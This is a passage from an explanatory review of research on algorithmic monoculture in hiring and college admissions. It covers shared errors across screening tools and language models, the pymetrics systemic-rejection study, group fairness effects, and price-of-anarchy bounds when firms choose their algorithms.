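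Under monoculture, an applicant's chance of a place doesn't depend on k, the number of firms she applies to. She needs to apply only to her favourite firm, since a score too low for that firm would be too low for all the others. Under polyculture, each extra application gives her another independent score, and so another chance of a lucky one.

Suppose that in the worked example k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 25. The cutoff under monoculture stays at 0.50. Under polyculture it falls from 0.96 to 0.89, because firms receive fewer applications, and the chances of a place are:

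| True value | Monoculture, any number of applications | Polyculture, 1 application | Polyculture, 5 applications | Polyculture, 25 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

An applicant with a true value of 0.45 who applies everywhere now has a better chance than one with a true value of 0.9 who applies once. Firms are also worse off, because they can't tell a strong applicant from a persistent one. Firm welfare under polyculture falls from 0.749 to about 0.731, still well above the 0.667 under monoculture.

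Peng and Garg found the same pattern in the census data when they let each applicant apply to between one and all five firms. In Texas, the accuracy of hiring (the share of hires with a true value of 1) changed by an average of 1.54% under polyculture and 0.056% under monoculture. In California, the figures were 0.58% and 0.061%. These averages measure the size of the change, whether accuracy rose or fell.

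In the simulations with ten firms, extra applications also helped more under polyculture at every setting, whether applicants chose their favourite firms or picked firms at random. But when some firms are more popular than others, one application may not be enough even under monoculture. Popular firms have higher cutoffs, so a weak applicant who applies only to the most popular firm may miss a place she could have had elsewhere.

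The number of applications matters for fairness if richer people can send more of them. Some American colleges charged application fees of up to $100 in 2022–2023. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a shared application system for American colleges, showing that in the year before, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Polyculture also puts pressure on everyone to apply to as many places as possible, even though the number of openings doesn't grow. Hedden and Raghavan agree that better-off applicants usually benefit most when extra effort improves people's chances, but they note that unemployed people may have more time to apply for jobs, and more reason to.

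## Partly shared errors and firms that choose their algorithm

In Peng and Garg's model, firms' errors about an applicant are either identical or independent. Real evaluations, whether by algorithms or human recruiters, fall somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent.

When errors are partly shared, each firm's error has a part common to all firms and a part of its own. With many firms, the firm-specific error that most favors an applicant is nearly the same size for every applicant, so only the shared part still distorts the ranking. The market therefore selects applicants as a single algorithm with only the shared error would.

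In the worked example, firm welfare then approaches 0.75 minus the variance of the shared part, provided that part is symmetric around zero and never larger than 0.5. The original error has a variance of about 0.083. If half of this variance is shared, firm welfare can't rise above about 0.71, however many firms there are, so about half the benefit of separate evaluations is lost.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

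Firms that buy screening tools from different vendors may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On HELM, the average pair of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

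Models from the same company agree more often, as do models with the same architecture or a similar size. On HELM, accuracy affects agreement much more than the company does. A regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. If this pattern has continued since 2025, today's models share even more of their errors. Some of the agreement may arise simply because some wrong answers are nearly right, which may make good models more likely to choose them.

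This is why a market with many vendors may not be a polyculture. Even competing vendors may use accurate models that fail on the same people. Hedden and Raghavan add that hiring algorithms tend to be trained on overlapping data and to evaluate the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much error the models share, because a mistake by the human rater makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

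They then used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the first experiment, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Only 0.3% would have gotten none if the firms had picked people at random, but that comparison isn't a fair test of shared errors, because random picks also ignore how good the applicants are. In the worked example, 20 firms with completely independent errors would leave about 34% of applicants without an interview, mostly because those applicants are weak.

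The second experiment used stable matching and is closer to Peng and Garg's model. As their theory predicts, firms hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen language model. They hired best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. These models share more errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

The experiment also supported the predictions for applicants. Applicants who got jobs liked them best when all firms used the same model. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. In Peng and Garg's theorem, the extra applications make no difference under monoculture. The experiment probably differs because each firm had only one job, so an applicant who applied to a single firm could lose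 her only chance to one stronger rival.

### When one group's scores are more alike

Firms may also agree more about some groups of people than about others. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) studies how this affects college admissions. An algorithm could cause such a difference if its data were less informative about one group, but more ordinary things can cause it too. In Chile in 2023, for example, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had priority at a school because of a sibling, compared with 15.6% of other students. A sibling usually gives a student priority at only one school, which makes the student's rankings at different schools less alike.

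In a small example of the effect, two colleges each have room for a quarter of all students, and each is the favourite of half the students. The students belong to two equal-sized groups, A and B, and each group's scores at each college are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A student's scores at the two colleges may be independent or identical.

| Scores at the two colleges | No place, group A | No place, group B | First choice, either group |
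|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for both groups | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Independent for A, identical for B | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Identical for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the cutoff P has to satisfy (P² + P)/2 = 1/2, because a student in group A goes without a place only if she misses the cutoff twice, while a student in group B goes without one if she misses it once. This gives P ≈ 0.62. Each college makes offers to 38% of each group, so an auditor who examined either college alone would find nothing wrong, even though only group A has a second chance.

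Castera and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. When one group's scores become more alike, more students in every group get their first choice, but more members of that group go without a place and fewer of the others do. The result depends on cutoffs falling as scores become more alike, which they prove for two colleges and, under standard symmetry conditions, for any number. Peng and Garg's fixed-number argument still holds, since half of all students go without a place in every row of the table, but group B can still lose places.

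### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, is the largest study of real hiring algorithms. It analysed data from a single vendor, pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then recommends applicants who score above 0.5. An applicant's results stay on file for 330 days, so several employers may judge her on the same games, usually with different models. This is a partial monoculture, although 42 of the models served more than one company.

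Bommasani and colleagues looked for systemic rejection, where screening algorithms reject someone at every position she applies to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline is more careful and uses each position's actual rejection rate. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people, but the observed rate was above the study's baseline for every number of applications.

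People who apply to ten positions are also unusual, since repeated failure gives someone a reason to keep applying. To avoid this problem, Bommasani and colleagues ran a simulation. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. All were recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by every model. The simulation then had each person apply to random positions from a set that people with overlapping applications had tried. To keep systemic rejection below 0.1%, applicants had to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applying to more positions still helped, which it wouldn't have done if all the models had made the same errors.

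For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Many different people and systems screened these applications, and the number of applicants who heard back from nobody was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

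The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to favor the same ones. Real applicants differ in quality, which pushes rejections above the baseline even if all errors are independent, as in the worked example. Bommasani and colleagues have no separate measure of quality, so they can't tell how much of the excess comes from shared errors and how much from models correctly rating the same people as poor fits.

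They also found that at 10.6% of positions, Black applicants passed at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful racial group, a significant difference. Pooling the figures for all positions hides this gap.

The study doesn't test Peng and Garg's argument about a fixed number of places, because its pass mark stays at 0.5 however many people clear it, instead of moving until every place is full. The researchers also don't know whom the employers hired, and the employers may have had far fewer jobs than recommended applicants. The figures are more relevant to Creel's version of the objection, which is about whether a human ever considers an application.

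### When firms can leave the monoculture

Peng and Garg also assign firms their algorithm, but a firm with a choice might switch. Suppose one of the 25 firms in the worked example replaces the shared algorithm with its own evaluations, which are no more accurate. It can now hire strong applicants whom the other 24 firms all rejected because of the same bad score. The average true value of its hires rises from 0.67 to about 0.80, so this monoculture would start to break up as soon as firms could choose their algorithm.

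Hedden and Raghavan argue on these grounds that market forces limit the harm. Free choice doesn't remove it entirely, since Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that two firms can both prefer an algorithm that leaves them worse off together. The usual measure of how bad such outcomes can get is the price of anarchy:

price of anarchy = best achievable welfare / welfare in the worst equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices that no firm can improve on by changing only its own. If the price of anarchy is 1, selfish choices don't reduce welfare, and if it is 2, they can reduce welfare to half of what was possible.

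Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound of two, which *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026, first presented in 2025) proves for a more general version of the two-firm model. This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm model. The firms still take turns hiring one person each, but there can be any number of firms, and each chooses its ranking from a menu of shared algorithms and private evaluators. The model assumes that no candidate is worth less than zero.

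The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible set of choices. Under the best choices, each firm would hire a particular person, but in the equilibrium an earlier firm may already have hired that person. If the people already hired by earlier firms account for at least half of the best possible welfare, the equilibrium achieves at least half of it too. Otherwise, at least half of the best possible welfare comes from people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each of those firms could switch to the ranking it uses under the best choices and expect to do at least as well as hiring that person. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least half of the best possible welfare.

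The step about switching requires that, however everyone else is ranked, a ranking is at least as likely to put two people in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform errors, among others, but their proof doesn't cover the Pareto errors under which polyculture fails in Peng and Garg's follow-up paper. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or 5 when δ is one half. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

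Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the bound can't be lowered. In their example, two candidates are valuable, one slightly more than the other, and a huge number are worthless. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and the rest at random. Another always ranks both valuable candidates near the top, so the firms hire both if they all use it. But it is an equilibrium for all firms to use the first algorithm, and then they almost certainly hire only one of the two. The best outcome here is also a monoculture, but with a better algorithm, so the price of anarchy measures the loss from selfish choice in general, not the loss from sharing an algorithm.

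A bound of two is a weak guarantee. In the worked example, random hiring would give firm welfare of 0.50 and the best possible is 0.75, a ratio of 1.5, so the bound wouldn't rule out even random hiring. The bound is more informative when a few candidates are worth far more than the rest. Hedden and Raghavan are probably right that typical losses are much smaller than the worst case, as they were in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

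It also doesn't apply to Peng and Garg's market, where applicants choose among offers, a case Kleinberg and colleagues leave open. They assume that rankings are free, but a real firm has to pay for its own evaluations and may keep using a cheap shared algorithm even though it would hire better people if it stopped.

### Chasing the same candidates

Every model so far assumes that firms keep going down their lists until they fill their jobs. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) give firms only one round of hiring. All firms see the same score for each applicant, which is her chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the applicants, and it makes an offer to everyone who passes. Applicants with several offers accept one at random, and the firms they turn down cannot replace them.

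If every firm interviews the highest scorers, they all interview the same people. Suppose an applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, scores are uniform between 0 and 1, two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and an applicant who passes one interview would pass the other. If both firms interview the top 20%, they hire 18% of all applicants between them. If they divide the top 40%, they hire 32%. When each firm can interview only a very small share of applicants, N firms that divide the applicants hire almost N times as many people as N firms that all interview the top scorers.

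In this model, selfish firms act sensibly if they know what the others are doing. For example, a firm may interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth because too many rivals want it. Baek and colleagues also calculate a price of anarchy, which stays below 1.15 in all their numerical tests. This is consistent with the bound of two because the two figures measure different things. Here the shared algorithm is fixed, firms choose whom to interview, and welfare is the number of people hired, regardless of their quality.

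Firms usually don't know whom their rivals are interviewing, and it is hard to learn this from experience. Suppose a firm would successfully hire 10% of the people it interviews from one pool and 15% from another. To have an 80% chance of identifying the better pool, it would need to interview 80 people from each. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform supplying the scores should tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate.

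If firms all pursue the same people, some jobs that somebody could have filled stay empty, and the fixed-number argument fails. Monoculture could then leave more people without work, as its critics feared. But Baek and colleagues don't model polyculture, so they don't show that it would do better. Firms with separate rankings would spread their interviews out more without trying to, but they would still compete for applicants who look strong to everyone.

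The outcome depends heavily on how many rounds firms get. Baek and colleagues place real hiring between their single round and the unlimited rounds that lead to a stable matching. Firms that hire too few people can also interview more candidates, but this is expensive. Suppose a candidate would get the same result in every firm's interview. Then, to hire the same number of people, 25 firms that all start at the top of the list need 25 times as many interviews as firms that divide the list among themselves.
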